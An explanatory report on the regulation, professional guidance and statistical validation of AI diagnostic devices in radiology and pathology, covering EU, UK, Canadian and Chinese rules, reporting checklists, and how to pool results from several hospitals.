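On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify both device regulations. The proposal would also amend the list in the AI Act that determines how the act applies to regulated products, according to the title of the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. Taylor Wessing describes the intended result as a system governed mainly by device law, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

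The Digital Omnibus made a similar change for machinery, and the Commission must write the AI Act's substantive requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The final text will determine whether the same happens for medical devices. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that in June 2026 several member states supported a single framework for AI-enabled devices, while some wanted to add to the proposed powers for setting sector-specific AI requirements. If lawmakers limit the AI Act without moving Articles 10 and 13 into device law, the duties to examine data for bias and report group performance could disappear before any device maker has had to meet them.

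Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the full Parliament had moved its vote from early 2027 to December 2026. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text, so the current rules remain in force.

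### What Europe makes public

The technical documentation stays private, and only the riskiest products need a public summary. These summaries matter more for pathology than for radiology, because most imaging software is exempt, while the IVDR puts software that helps diagnose cancer in class C, where a summary is required. Older class C products can stay on sale under the previous rules until the end of 2028 if their manufacturers met the interim deadlines, so some may not have a summary yet.

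Eudamed, the EU's public device database, identifies products and their certificates, but its registration entries do not contain test results by site or subgroup. The AI Act sets up another database for high-risk systems, which covers uses such as hiring and education but not medical devices. From 2028, the instructions for use should therefore become the main new source of information for hospitals, subject to the terms of Article 13.

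### United Kingdom

Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulations. Great Britain applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the older European directives, and also accepts CE-marked products under transitional arrangements. The 2002 regulations have no specific requirements for trained models, test sites or demographic subgroups. Much software falls into class I, which the manufacturer certifies itself. For higher classes, an approved body (the British counterpart of a notified body) assesses the software.

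The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK device regulator, has tried to fill the gap with guidance. In 2021 it published principles for machine learning in medical devices with the FDA and Health Canada, and in 2022 it set out a work program on software and AI that included bias. It runs the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through difficult questions about real products. None of these measures adds a legal duty to report performance by subgroup.

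The UK government commissioned an independent review of equity in medical devices after evidence that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, can overestimate it in people with darker skin. Margaret Whitehead, a public health professor, led the review, and the final report appeared in March 2024. On AI, the reviewers asked developers to be open about the diversity and completeness of their data at every stage. They also wanted the MHRA to place all but the simplest, lowest-risk AI devices in class IIa or higher, which would end self-certification for most of them.

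In its response, published the same day, the government broadly supported the review's aims but changed no regulation. It said that the MHRA was asking applicants to explain how they would address bias. This request has limited reach because the MHRA does not certify most devices itself. It mainly sees applications for clinical investigations, and a company that tests its software only on stored images may never need to submit one.

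In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, led by Alastair Denniston, an ophthalmologist and researcher. The commission was asked to recommend a new regulatory framework during 2026, and it collected evidence from December 2025 to February 2026. Its recommendations bind manufacturers only if the government turns them into law.

### International principles

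The International Medical Device Regulators Forum is a voluntary group whose members include the regulators of the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, China and Japan. In January 2025 it published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice, which build on the 2021 principles from the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA. Under these principles, manufacturers should use data that represent the intended patients and keep test data independent of training data. They should consider whether the two datasets share patients, equipment or sites, so they would need to justify a random split of one hospital's records. Test plans should consider important subgroups, and users should receive clear information about the device's performance and limits.

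The EU guidance on representative data follows the wording of the 2021 principles, in places almost phrase for phrase. A manufacturer that prepares its data with these principles in mind will therefore have done much of what regulators in several markets recommend. The forum cannot enforce the principles.

The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) for governments, many of which have no specialist device reviewers. It recommends external validation on an independent dataset that represents the intended population and setting, with clear documentation of the dataset and results. It also suggests matching the strength of clinical evidence to the risk, with randomized trials for the riskiest tools. To address bias, it suggests reporting the sex, race and ethnicity of the people in the training data. This would show which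 groups are missing from the data, but not how well the model works for them.

### Canada and China

Health Canada published its guidance on machine learning-enabled devices in February 2025. The agency asks manufacturers to show that their data suit the Canadian population and clinical practice, and to consider factors such as sex, gender, age, race and skin pigmentation. It encourages them to supply separate results for subgroups but does not set a required number of sites.

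Health Canada requires study information in applications for class III and IV devices, but for class II devices the manufacturer signs an attestation that it holds evidence of safety and effectiveness. Although Health Canada can ask for more, it may license a class II device without having read any subgroup results. It also releases clinical information for some class III and IV devices after its decision, so outsiders can see more than they can for comparable imaging products in the EU.

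China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) is the most explicit about testing across sites. In its 2019 review points for deep-learning software that supports clinical decisions, the NMPA's device evaluation center called for clinical trials at institutions other than the main sources of the training data, with as many sites and as wide a geographical spread as possible, to confirm that the algorithm generalizes. This is closer to a general expectation of external validation than anything in EU law. In its 2022 guideline on AI medical devices, the center added detail on data quality and on the diversity of patients, institutions and equipment, and asked manufacturers to analyze the factors that affect performance.

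These Chinese documents are also guidance, but manufacturers have good reason to follow them because reviewers use them. A trial at many Chinese hospitals can still provide little evidence about patients elsewhere, because the hospitals share a health system and serve largely similar populations. For the same reason, a foreign manufacturer cannot assume that American or European results will satisfy Chinese reviewers.

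### How the rules compare

None of the bodies in the table prescribes a formula for bias or a maximum acceptable gap between subgroups, so the bias column shows the closest requirement or request.

| Body | Instrument | Binding? | Sites | Subgroups | Bias measure | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Special controls | Yes | Multiple sites in the pathology rule; none named in the main radiology rules | Results by confounder or important cohort | None | Results in labeling |
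| FDA | 2025 draft guidance | No | At least three US sites as an example, generally separate from development sites | Sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site, equipment | Subgroup results with confidence intervals | Summary recommended; subgroup results not on its list |
| EU | MDR | Yes | No number | Target groups that the manufacturer declares | None | Summary for class III and implants only |
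| EU | IVDR | Yes | No number | Study population compared with target population | None | Summary for classes C and D |
| EU | AI Act | Yes, for devices from August 2, 2028 | Data suited to the geographical and functional setting | Accuracy by group in the technical file; in instructions "when appropriate" | Duty to examine data and mitigate bias | Instructions for users; no public results |
| MDCG and AI Board | MDCG 2025-6 | No | Location as one patient characteristic | Age, sex, race and others; find groups with weak performance | None | No new public document |
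| United Kingdom | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Yes, in Great Britain | None specified | None specified | None | No public performance summary |
| MHRA | AI guidance and 2021 joint principles | No | Independence of training and test sites | Important subgroups | None | Information for users |
| Regulators' forum | Good Machine Learning Practice (2025) | No | Links between datasets through shared sites | Important subgroups | None | Information for users |
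| WHO | Regulatory considerations (2023) | No | Independent external dataset | Representative population | Reporting of who is in the data | Clear documentation encouraged |
| Health Canada | 2025 guidance | No, but classes II to IV need a license | Data suited to Canadian practice; no number | Sex, gender, age, race, skin pigmentation | Separate subgroup results encouraged | Clinical information for some class III and IV devices |
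| NMPA | 2019 review points and 2022 guideline | No, but reviewers apply them | Many trial sites, different from main training sources | Diversity of patients and equipment | Analysis of factors affecting performance | Review reports for some innovative devices |

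## What professional bodies and reporting checklists ask for

Professional bodies can influence the people who buy an AI-enabled device, publish studies of it or judge the evidence for it, but they cannot keep it off the market. Radiology and pathology societies and the main accreditor of American hospitals write guidance for hospitals and departments. Research groups write reporting checklists for authors and journals, which list what a paper should contain. Other groups write tools for assessing finished studies or datasets. Almost all of these documents are voluntary.

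### Guidance for radiology departments

Five societies representing radiologists in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice in January 2024. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) warn that a product's error rate in use can differ substantially from its test results if the scanners, protocols, patient demographics or disease prevalence are different. Ideally, they write, every site would run a statistically rigorous evaluation on its own data before adopting a product. Since this may not be feasible, they say a hospital should at least compare its patients and equipment with those in the test data. For example, it should hesitate to adopt a model that the company tested only on MRI scanners from a manufacturer the hospital doesn't use.

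Even this minimum depends on the developer, because a hospital needs a description of the test data to make the comparison. The societies are also inconsistent about how necessary local testing is, and later call it "essential". Their example is a commercial breast-screening product whose users had to reset the threshold after an update substantially changed the share of women recalled for further tests.

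The societies also advise regulators to watch for two common faults in developers' evidence: giving a single accuracy figure with no range, and not reporting the conditions in which the product makes errors.

In 2026 the Council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter (a formal statement of good practice) for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The version put to the Council, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, calls for local acceptance testing, in which a radiology practice checks that a product performs as expected, either on a system separate from patient care or with a few users. Test images should vary in quality and come from a variety of machines and protocols. The practice should decide in advance what performance is acceptable for its own patient populations and types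 of examination. Once the product is in use, the practice should continuously monitor accuracy and subgroup performance. The text sets no minimum number of cases and no pass mark.

The college says a practice with a few hundred suitable cases should track subgroup performance, but it only encourages manufacturers, even those with thousands of cases, to report it. It also encourages them to summarize their training and evaluation data and to flag changes in subgroup performance with each new version.

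The ACR states that its practice parameters do not set a legal standard of care, and it cautions against using them in lawsuits. It cites an Iowa Supreme Court decision that relied on this disclaimer, but also an Arizona judge's opinion that specialty guidelines are useful in determining what a doctor owes a patient.

The ACR also runs a recognition program called ARCH-AI. According to AHRA, an association for imaging managers, facilities earn recognition by attesting that they have governance, acceptance testing and monitoring in place. Recognition is therefore based on the facility's own account of its procedures and provides no evidence that a particular product is accurate.

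Another ACR tool, a calculator on its product database, uses local disease prevalence to predict how a product will perform. If a product has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, half its alerts are correct when one patient in ten has the disease, but only about 8% are correct when one in a hundred does. The calculator assumes that the published sensitivity and specificity hold at the new hospital, an assumption that a local test would check.

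The college's Assess-AI registry collects real-world results from AI products used in hospitals. A language model extracts the finding from each radiologist's report, and the registry measures how often the product's output matches that finding. Sites can compare their figures with national benchmarks for the same use, such as detecting a brain bleed or a collapsed lung. The registry also collects anonymized patient demographics, so it could in principle show subgroup performance across many hospitals. But agreement is a weak substitute for accuracy, because if the software and the radiologist both miss a small bleed, the registry counts a match. A radiologist who saw the software's output before writing the report may also have been swayed by it.

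### The British division of labor

The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) sets minimum standards for British imaging departments to follow between regulatory approval and routine use. Suppliers' bids should include evidence of independent validation. The department should then run the product in shadow mode, where the product processes real patients' images but clinicians do not use its findings. It should also test the product on a local set of positive and negative cases, including cancers that the department's radiologists missed.

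The college says this local test should confirm that the software works as intended with the local population, staff, scanners and systems. It should not redefine the product's performance figures, which the manufacturer should already have made clear. To detect bias, the college recommends external validation on large datasets with enough technical and demographic variety to reveal differences between groups. Few departments could assemble such a dataset, and the college noted in 2024 that benchmark datasets were scarce and that there was little independent evaluation of chest X-ray AI in British patients.

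The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (January 2026) recommends that suppliers give hospitals model cards summarizing the composition and limitations of the training data. It also recommends that the MHRA state its confidence in those data in its public assessment reports. Both recommendations concern the training data, so neither would require a company to report sensitivity for any subgroup.

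In March 2026 the college followed with *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, which advises departments to audit outputs against a reference standard where possible, compare results across scanners, and watch for changes in demographics, referrals and prevalence. Since October 2024, British providers have also had to keep, by law, an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionizing radiation. The inventory must list the company, product, version and installation years, but does not have to include performance.

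### Pathology laboratories

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) represents pathologists and accredits laboratories, so it can turn advice into items that inspectors check. Its 2025 accreditation checklists, released that December, included a revised section on digital pathology. According to Newitt (2026) in *CAP TODAY*, the college's magazine, CAP made the revision partly to keep up with AI. The changes Newitt describes mostly concern remote work, such as recording where a pathologist was when reading a slide, and none sets a performance test for AI.

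Albert (2025), in the same magazine, reports that laboratories must nevertheless fully validate AI tools, even those FDA has authorized. The college's AI committee was preparing an implementation guide, due for submission to a journal in 2026. The college had no formal guideline on evaluating model performance, only a 2024 concept paper with 15 recommendations. Committee chair Matthew Hanna and his coauthors had judged the published evidence too thin for a guideline, but by late 2025 Hanna thought there was almost enough.

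Albert describes how the University of Texas Medical Branch validated a prostate cancer program from Ibex on 318 of its own archived slides, 104 with cancer and 214 without. The department's interim chair reviewed every slide to confirm the original diagnosis. The program rated 91% of the cancer slides as high probability and the rest as medium. It also rated two benign slides as high. The laboratory reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99%.

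The 100% sensitivity and 99% specificity use different thresholds. If only high ratings count as detections, the program had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 99%. If medium ratings also count, it found every cancer, but its specificity then depends on how many benign slides were rated medium, which Albert's account does not give.

The test still provided useful local evidence because the slides were prepared in the laboratory that would use the program and included small tumors, unusual variants and benign tissue that resembles cancer. But it could provide little evidence about patient subgroups. If ten of the 104 cancers had come from Black patients and the program had found all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group would be about 72% to 100%.

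### Hospital-wide guidance and certification

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health care organizations and technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* says a hospital should ask a vendor how it tested the tool, how it evaluated bias and in which populations, and whether it is willing to tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital. The hospital should also determine whether the algorithm has been tested on the kinds of patients it serves, and should check for bias in its own data before and after deployment, alone or with the vendor.

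A vendor could answer several of these questions by describing its method without giving any subgroup results. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in their summary of the guidance, *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, that hospitals should "require" vendors to supply validation and bias-testing data. The guidance only advises hospitals to request information, and the Coalition for Health AI says that organizations may interpret its recommendations flexibly.

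Hospitals need accreditation to bill public and private insurers, so adding the guidance to accreditation requirements could give it much more force, as Palmieri and colleagues point out. The Joint Commission had not done this when they wrote, but it has since started a voluntary certification, the law firm Hooper Lundy reported on June 12, 2026. The program assesses a hospital's governance, data management, bias reduction, monitoring and training. It does not certify AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital could therefore use a device with no published results by race or sex, provided the hospital has a sound process for managing that risk.

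### Who should test locally

The professional bodies agree that a product can fail at a new hospital, but they differ on who should check for this and how. CAP's position makes the laboratory responsible for a full validation. The ACR also wants each practice to test, though it allows outside or regional support for some roles. The five radiology societies accept a comparison of populations as a fallback. The Royal College of Radiologists leaves the performance figures to the manufacturer and independent evaluators and asks the department to check that the product works in its setting. The Joint Commission lets a hospital share the work with its vendor.

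Many American hospitals do less testing than any of these bodies would like. Palmieri and colleagues cite research finding that 61% of hospitals using AI or predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. They note that nearly two thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Hospitals this small are likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor, and may lack the expertise for an independent bias audit.

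They also question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same evaluation. State licensing boards do much of the work of assessing doctors' competence, so hospitals do not have to start from scratch, but no equivalent body exists for AI. CHAI has proposed a network of private assurance laboratories to vet algorithms. The Biden administration supported the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics worry that CHAI, which has many industry members, could entrench the largest vendors and act as an unofficial regulator.

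Central testing makes the most sense for subgroups, because a developer or an assurance laboratory can pool cases from many hospitals until it has enough patients in a small group. A 90-bed hospital will never have enough on its own. Central testing cannot cover every local scanner setting or staining method, however, so some on-site checking is still necessary. The British division of labor suits this need for both kinds of testing, but only if the manufacturer's subgroup results exist and reach the hospital, because the shadow-mode test is too small to replace them.

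The choice also affects who is liable when something goes wrong. Palmieri and colleagues expect courts to draw on guidance from reputable bodies when deciding what counts as reasonable care. A doctor could cite the Joint Commission's guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible for testing. A small hospital might then be liable for not doing an audit it could not afford, although courts may take its resources into account.

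### Checklists for authors and journals

A reporting checklist sets out what readers need to know to judge a study. Four cover most published research on medical AI:

- CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, which Tejani and colleagues updated in 2024, has 44 items.
- TRIPOD+AI, published by Collins and colleagues in 2024, covers models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome.
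- STARD-AI, published by Sounderajah and colleagues in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.
- CONSORT-AI, published by Liu and colleagues in 2020, covers randomized trials.

STARD-AI and CONSORT-AI extend older general checklists, so some entries below come from those checklists. The table separates items that call for a performance result from those that call only for a description.

| Checklist | External data | Sites | Demographics | Performance by subgroup |
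|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | "Testing on external data": a description, or a reason for having none | Description of data sources | Description: "Demographic and clinical characteristics of cases in each partition" | No separate item |
| TRIPOD+AI | Description of how development and test data differ | Description: "number and location of centres"; results by hospital only "if examined" | Description for each data source | Result with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups" |
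| STARD-AI | Description of the data's source and how the authors divided them | Description of setting and location | Description of participants | Result, if the authors analyzed variation in accuracy |
| CONSORT-AI | No separate item | Description of the trial's settings | Description for each arm of the trial | Result, if the authors did a subgroup analysis |

Of the four, TRIPOD+AI requests subgroup results most directly. It also calls for a description of known health inequalities in the condition being studied and any steps taken to make the model fair. But researchers decide which subgroups are "key", and those who report none could still claim to follow the checklist. The item on hospitals is weaker, since a team that pooled data from ten hospitals and never compared them has nothing to report under it.

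CLAIM, the checklist for imaging, has the same gap. A team can complete its demographic item by giving the age and sex of the patients in the training, tuning and test sets, without showing whether the model worked equally well in men and women.

None of the checklists requires external validation. They are reporting standards, so a team that tested its model at one hospital can comply fully by saying so. Tejani and colleagues tried to clear up confusion over the word "validation" by recommending "internal testing" and "external testing" instead.

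Any enforcement of these checklists comes from journals, which can ask for a completed copy with each submission. *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, which published CLAIM, asks contributors to follow it. Regulators do not require the checklists, so a manufacturer that never publishes a paper has no reason to complete one, although Brady and colleagues recommend that studies submitted to regulators ideally meet established reporting standards.

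### Tools for judging studies and datasets

PROBAST+AI (Moons and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for reviewing prediction studies, for example in a systematic review. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Reviewers use the answers to rate the quality of the development and the risk of bias in the evaluation, which is the risk that flaws in the study distort its results.

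The reviewer also rates applicability, or how well the study's patients, inputs and outcomes match the question under review. A careful test at three university hospitals could be rated at low risk of bias but still raise concerns about applicability to a rural clinic. The rating can affect a review's conclusions, but it does not directly affect whether the product stays on sale.

STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations about health datasets, which Alderman and colleagues published after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen are for dataset creators, who should document who is in the data, who is missing and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. The other 11 are for people who use a dataset to build or test a model. These users should identify groups at risk of worse results in the intended use and evaluate the model in those groups.

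FUTURE-AI (Lekadir and colleagues, 2025) is broader. It recommends 30 practices for building and deploying medical AI, agreed on by 117 experts from 50 countries. Developers should collect data on patients' characteristics, evaluate bias, and test on external datasets or at multiple sites. They should also show that a tool is clinically valid in the hospitals that will use it, so they share some of the work that CAP assigns to the laboratory.

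Neither document has legal force. Buyers, funders and ethics committees can make the recommendations conditions of purchase, funding or approval, which would have more effect than endorsing them in general terms.

### Whether checklists change reporting

AI research was poorly reported before the AI-specific checklists appeared. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 papers from 2018 and 2019 on machine-learning prediction models against the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist. The median paper reported 38.7% of the applicable items. In a 2021 companion review, the same group used the original PROBAST tool and rated 87% of the analyses in these papers at high risk of bias.

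Randomized trials seem to be reported much more completely than accuracy studies. Martindale and colleagues (2024) assessed 65 trials of AI interventions published after CONSORT-AI and found that the median trial reported 90% of its items. The checklist probably explains only part of this result, because only ten of the trials stated that they had used it, and three of the 52 journals that published them explicitly endorsed or required it. Trials also have a longer tradition of registration and standardized reporting than accuracy studies do. Some trials did not report the version of the algorithm, so a hospital cannot tell whether they tested the product it is buying.

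Experience with an older checklist suggests that reporting improves slowly. Korevaar and colleagues (2015) checked diagnostic accuracy studies against the first STARD checklist, a 25-item list published in 2003. Papers from 2000 reported an average of 11.9 items, and papers from 2012 reported 15.3. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from a general rise in standards.

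A randomized experiment in animal research gives clearer evidence on whether requesting a checklist improves reporting. Hair and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* either to the usual process or to a request for a completed checklist for ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for animal studies. None of the accepted papers in either group complied in full, and reporting clearly improved on only one subitem. The journal's editors did not check whether the completed checklists matched the manuscripts.

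## How performance across sites is tested

A completed checklist shows how a team described its test, but the value of the result depends on how the team ran it. A sound multi-site test follows a set order, and most of the steps prevent developers, who hope for a good result, from influencing the outcome.

1. Freeze the model and its threshold. The developer records the exact version and changes nothing afterwards. FDA's draft asks manufacturers to assess any difference between the version they tested and the one they release.
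2. Choose sites that supplied no development data and that resemble the places where clinicians will use the device.
3. Sequester the test data. Developers should not see the data, the experts who set the reference standard should not see the device's output, and the people who interpret that output should not see the reference standard.
4. Write the analysis plan before anyone runs the model on the test set. It names the main measure, the result that will count as success and the handling of missing data.
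5. Report each site separately, with its numbers of diseased and healthy patients, a confidence interval, and an account of every patient the team left out.
6. Pool the site results into an average, and report how far the sites differ.

If developers reset the threshold at each test hospital until the device catches 90% of cancers, its sensitivity will be 90% everywhere, even at a hospital where the original threshold would have caught 75%. If they plan to reset the threshold for every customer, they should freeze the resetting procedure and test that procedure.

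*TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing diagnostic AI, calls for results by site, not just pooled averages. Incomplete reporting makes pooling harder. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* combined six external validation studies of models that predict this surgical complication. None reported a standard error, so the reviewers had to reconstruct it, and one study also gave no confidence interval.

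The last step should combine the results from each site rather than pooling their patients. When patients are pooled, a model can score higher by recognizing which hospital they came from, as the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues could.

### What differs between hospitals

Differences between sites affect sensitivity and specificity, as well as positive predictive value and calibration, which hospitals notice in daily use. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. For example, if a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should have the disease.

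| What varies | Effect on sensitivity and specificity | Effect on predictive value and calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Advanced disease is easier to detect and raises sensitivity; conditions that resemble the disease lower specificity | More false alarms lower predictive value; predicted risks can be wrong for types of patient the model rarely saw |
| Prevalence | None, if the patients are otherwise alike | Where the disease is rarer, predictive value falls and predicted risks are too high |
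| Scanners | Higher scores raise sensitivity and lower specificity, and lower scores do the reverse; poor images can reduce both | Predicted risks rise or fall with the scores |
| Imaging protocols | Thicker image slices can hide small lesions and lower sensitivity | Predicted risks are too low for the hidden lesions |
| Staining of tissue slides | Darker or paler stains can shift scores, as scanners do | Predicted risks shift with the scores |
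| Reference standard | Random errors in the standard make an accurate device look worse on both measures | A looser definition of disease makes predicted risks look too low |

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how a model's performance varies with the patients it is tested on. In a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centers had a malignant tumor, against 10% elsewhere. The prediction models had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centers and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. A narrower range of patients also lowers the AUC, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. Across 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences between the development and external patients raised it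 to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from a more uniform population.

Equipment and hospital routine can account for much of a model's apparent performance. One model for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to chance. Van Calster and colleagues write that a model can also perform worse on measurements taken under a stricter protocol, because it was trained on looser ones.

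Experts also disagree when they label cases for the reference standard. When seven radiologists labeled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. Even occasional labeling errors matter when the disease is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the reference standard wrongly labels 5% of the healthy ones, 45 people, as diseased. A perfect device would flag only the 100 real cases and appear to have a sensitivity of 69% (100 of 145).

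Calibration usually worsens more than the AUC when the setting changes. EuroSCORE, a model for deaths after heart surgery, predicted a mortality of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when the actual figure was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and the actual figure had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so reporting only the AUC would have hidden the growing error in predicted mortality.

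### Four study designs

The simplest design is a random split of one dataset into development and test patients. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, argue that researchers wrongly see this as a strength. A random split can show whether a model has memorized its training patients, but not how it performs at a new hospital. A team that dislikes the result can also split the data again until it gets a better one.

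A random split is also imprecise in small datasets. Collins and colleagues repeatedly sampled records from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, using 70% of each sample to develop a model predicting death and 30% to test it. With samples of a few hundred patients, the test AUCs varied widely. With very large samples, the split added almost nothing to a test on the development data. The researchers accept that developers of deep-learning models may still need to split their data, because the alternatives involve refitting the model many times, but they want both parts to be very large.

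Internal testing can also favor the wrong model. *Bridging the Generalisation Gap* (2025) simulated eight hospitals, trained models on most of them and tested on the rest. The complex models scored higher than logistic regression in internal tests, but their performance fell more at the held-out hospitals as the differences between sites grew. In real hospitals, the size of this effect would depend on how much the sites differ.

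In leave-one-site-out testing, a team with data from nine regions trains on eight, tests on the ninth, and repeats this until every region has been the test set once. When a COVID-19 model was tested this way on 74,944 British patients, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. The method shows how much performance varies between sites, and the final model can still be trained on all the data. But the nine models tested differ slightly from each other and from the final model, and all the sites may belong to one health system or research network.

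One part of a product can also perform consistently across sites while another does not. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) reports a leave-one-site-out test at eight research centers. When predicting how soon patients would decline, the system scored between 0.904 and 0.968 on the C-index, a version of the AUC for the timing of events. A second network in the same system, which estimated each patient's starting point on the path of decline, explained 62% of the variation between patients at its best center and 3% at its worst.

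External validation results apply directly to the product on sale, but they cover only the hospitals tested, at the time of the test. A lower score also does not show why performance fell. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) measured how closely each patient at an external hospital resembled those at the development hospitals. Prediction error was higher for patients who resembled them less, so part of the apparent failure came from unfamiliar types of patient. Such a model might still suit hospitals whose patients resemble the original ones. Collins and colleagues warn that many teams test on whatever dataset is easy to get, and that favorable results are probably more likely to be published.

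In a prospective multi-site study, the model runs on new patients as they arrive. This reveals problems that don't show up in curated archives, such as missing data, new scanner software or results that arrive too late to help. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends starting with silent validation, also called shadow mode. A silent study cannot show whether clinicians would act well on the output; that requires a reader study or a trial. Prospective studies are also slow for uncommon diseases. If 1% of patients have the disease, a site needs about 10,000 patients to find 100 cases.

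### How to pool the sites

Sites differ for two reasons: chance, because each tests a limited number of patients, and real differences in performance. A random-effects model separates them. Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, explains the model in *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*. The result at site *i* is

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + εᵢ

Here μ is the average performance across all hospitals of this kind, uᵢ is site *i*'s true difference from that average, and εᵢ is its sampling error. The model assumes that the uᵢ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, so a large τ means that the device's performance depends heavily on the hospital.

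If sᵢ is the standard error at site *i*, each site has the weight wᵢ = 1 / (τ² + sᵢ²), and the pooled average is m = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with standard error SE = √(1 / Σwᵢ). Two intervals follow:

- Confidence interval for the average: m ± t × SE
- Prediction interval for a new site: m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

With *k* sites, the multiplier t comes from the t distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, so it is large when *k* is small.

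Suppose a developer tests a device at five hospitals and gets AUCs of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82. For simplicity, this example ignores the sampling error within each site, so all five have the same weight. The average is 0.89 and the standard deviation, used as τ, is 0.051. The standard error of the average is 0.051 / √5 = 0.023, and t for five sites is 2.78.

The confidence interval is 0.89 ± 0.06, or about 0.83 to 0.95. The prediction interval is 0.89 ± 0.16, or about 0.73 to 1.00, since an AUC cannot exceed 1. A hospital deciding whether to buy the device needs the prediction interval, because the device's performance there may differ from the average across sites.

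The cap at 1.00 is a sign that the normal distribution fits AUCs near the top of the scale poorly. Many analysts therefore convert each AUC to its log odds, pool those and convert the result back. For the same five sites, this gives a prediction interval of about 0.62 to 0.98, so the choice of scale moves the lower end by 0.11.

Ignoring sampling error, by contrast, overstates the variation between sites. By a common formula, an AUC of 0.90 estimated from 20 diseased and 200 healthy patients has a standard error of about 0.047, nearly as large as the spread between the five sites. If the sites were that small, chance could explain most of their differences, and a prediction interval that accounted for sampling error would be narrower.

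Both intervals also assume that the new hospital is the same kind of hospital as those in the test. Results from five university hospitals provide no basis for predicting performance at a rural clinic. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends that researchers name the kinds of variation they tested, such as sites, devices or surgeons, and limit their conclusions to those.

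### Why three sites are weak evidence about a fourth

The table keeps the average of 0.89 and the standard deviation of 0.051 from the example and changes only the number of sites.

| Sites | t | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for the next site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.76 to 1.00 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.83 to 0.95 | 0.73 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
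| 30 | 2.05 | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.78 to 1.00 |

Adding sites can make the average as precise as the developer likes, but the prediction interval stops shrinking at about 0.79 to 0.99 because performance differs between hospitals. With three sites, τ is estimated from only three numbers, which is why t is so large. An older convention uses one fewer degree of freedom, which raises t to 12.7 for three sites and widens the prediction interval to run from far worse than chance to perfect.

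Three sites can also miss a problem. If the device performs badly at one hospital in five, the chance that three hospitals picked at random include none of the bad ones is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With ten hospitals, the chance falls to 11%. FDA's example of at least three American sites is therefore enough to catch a common failure but not a fairly rare one.

### How many patients, and how many sites

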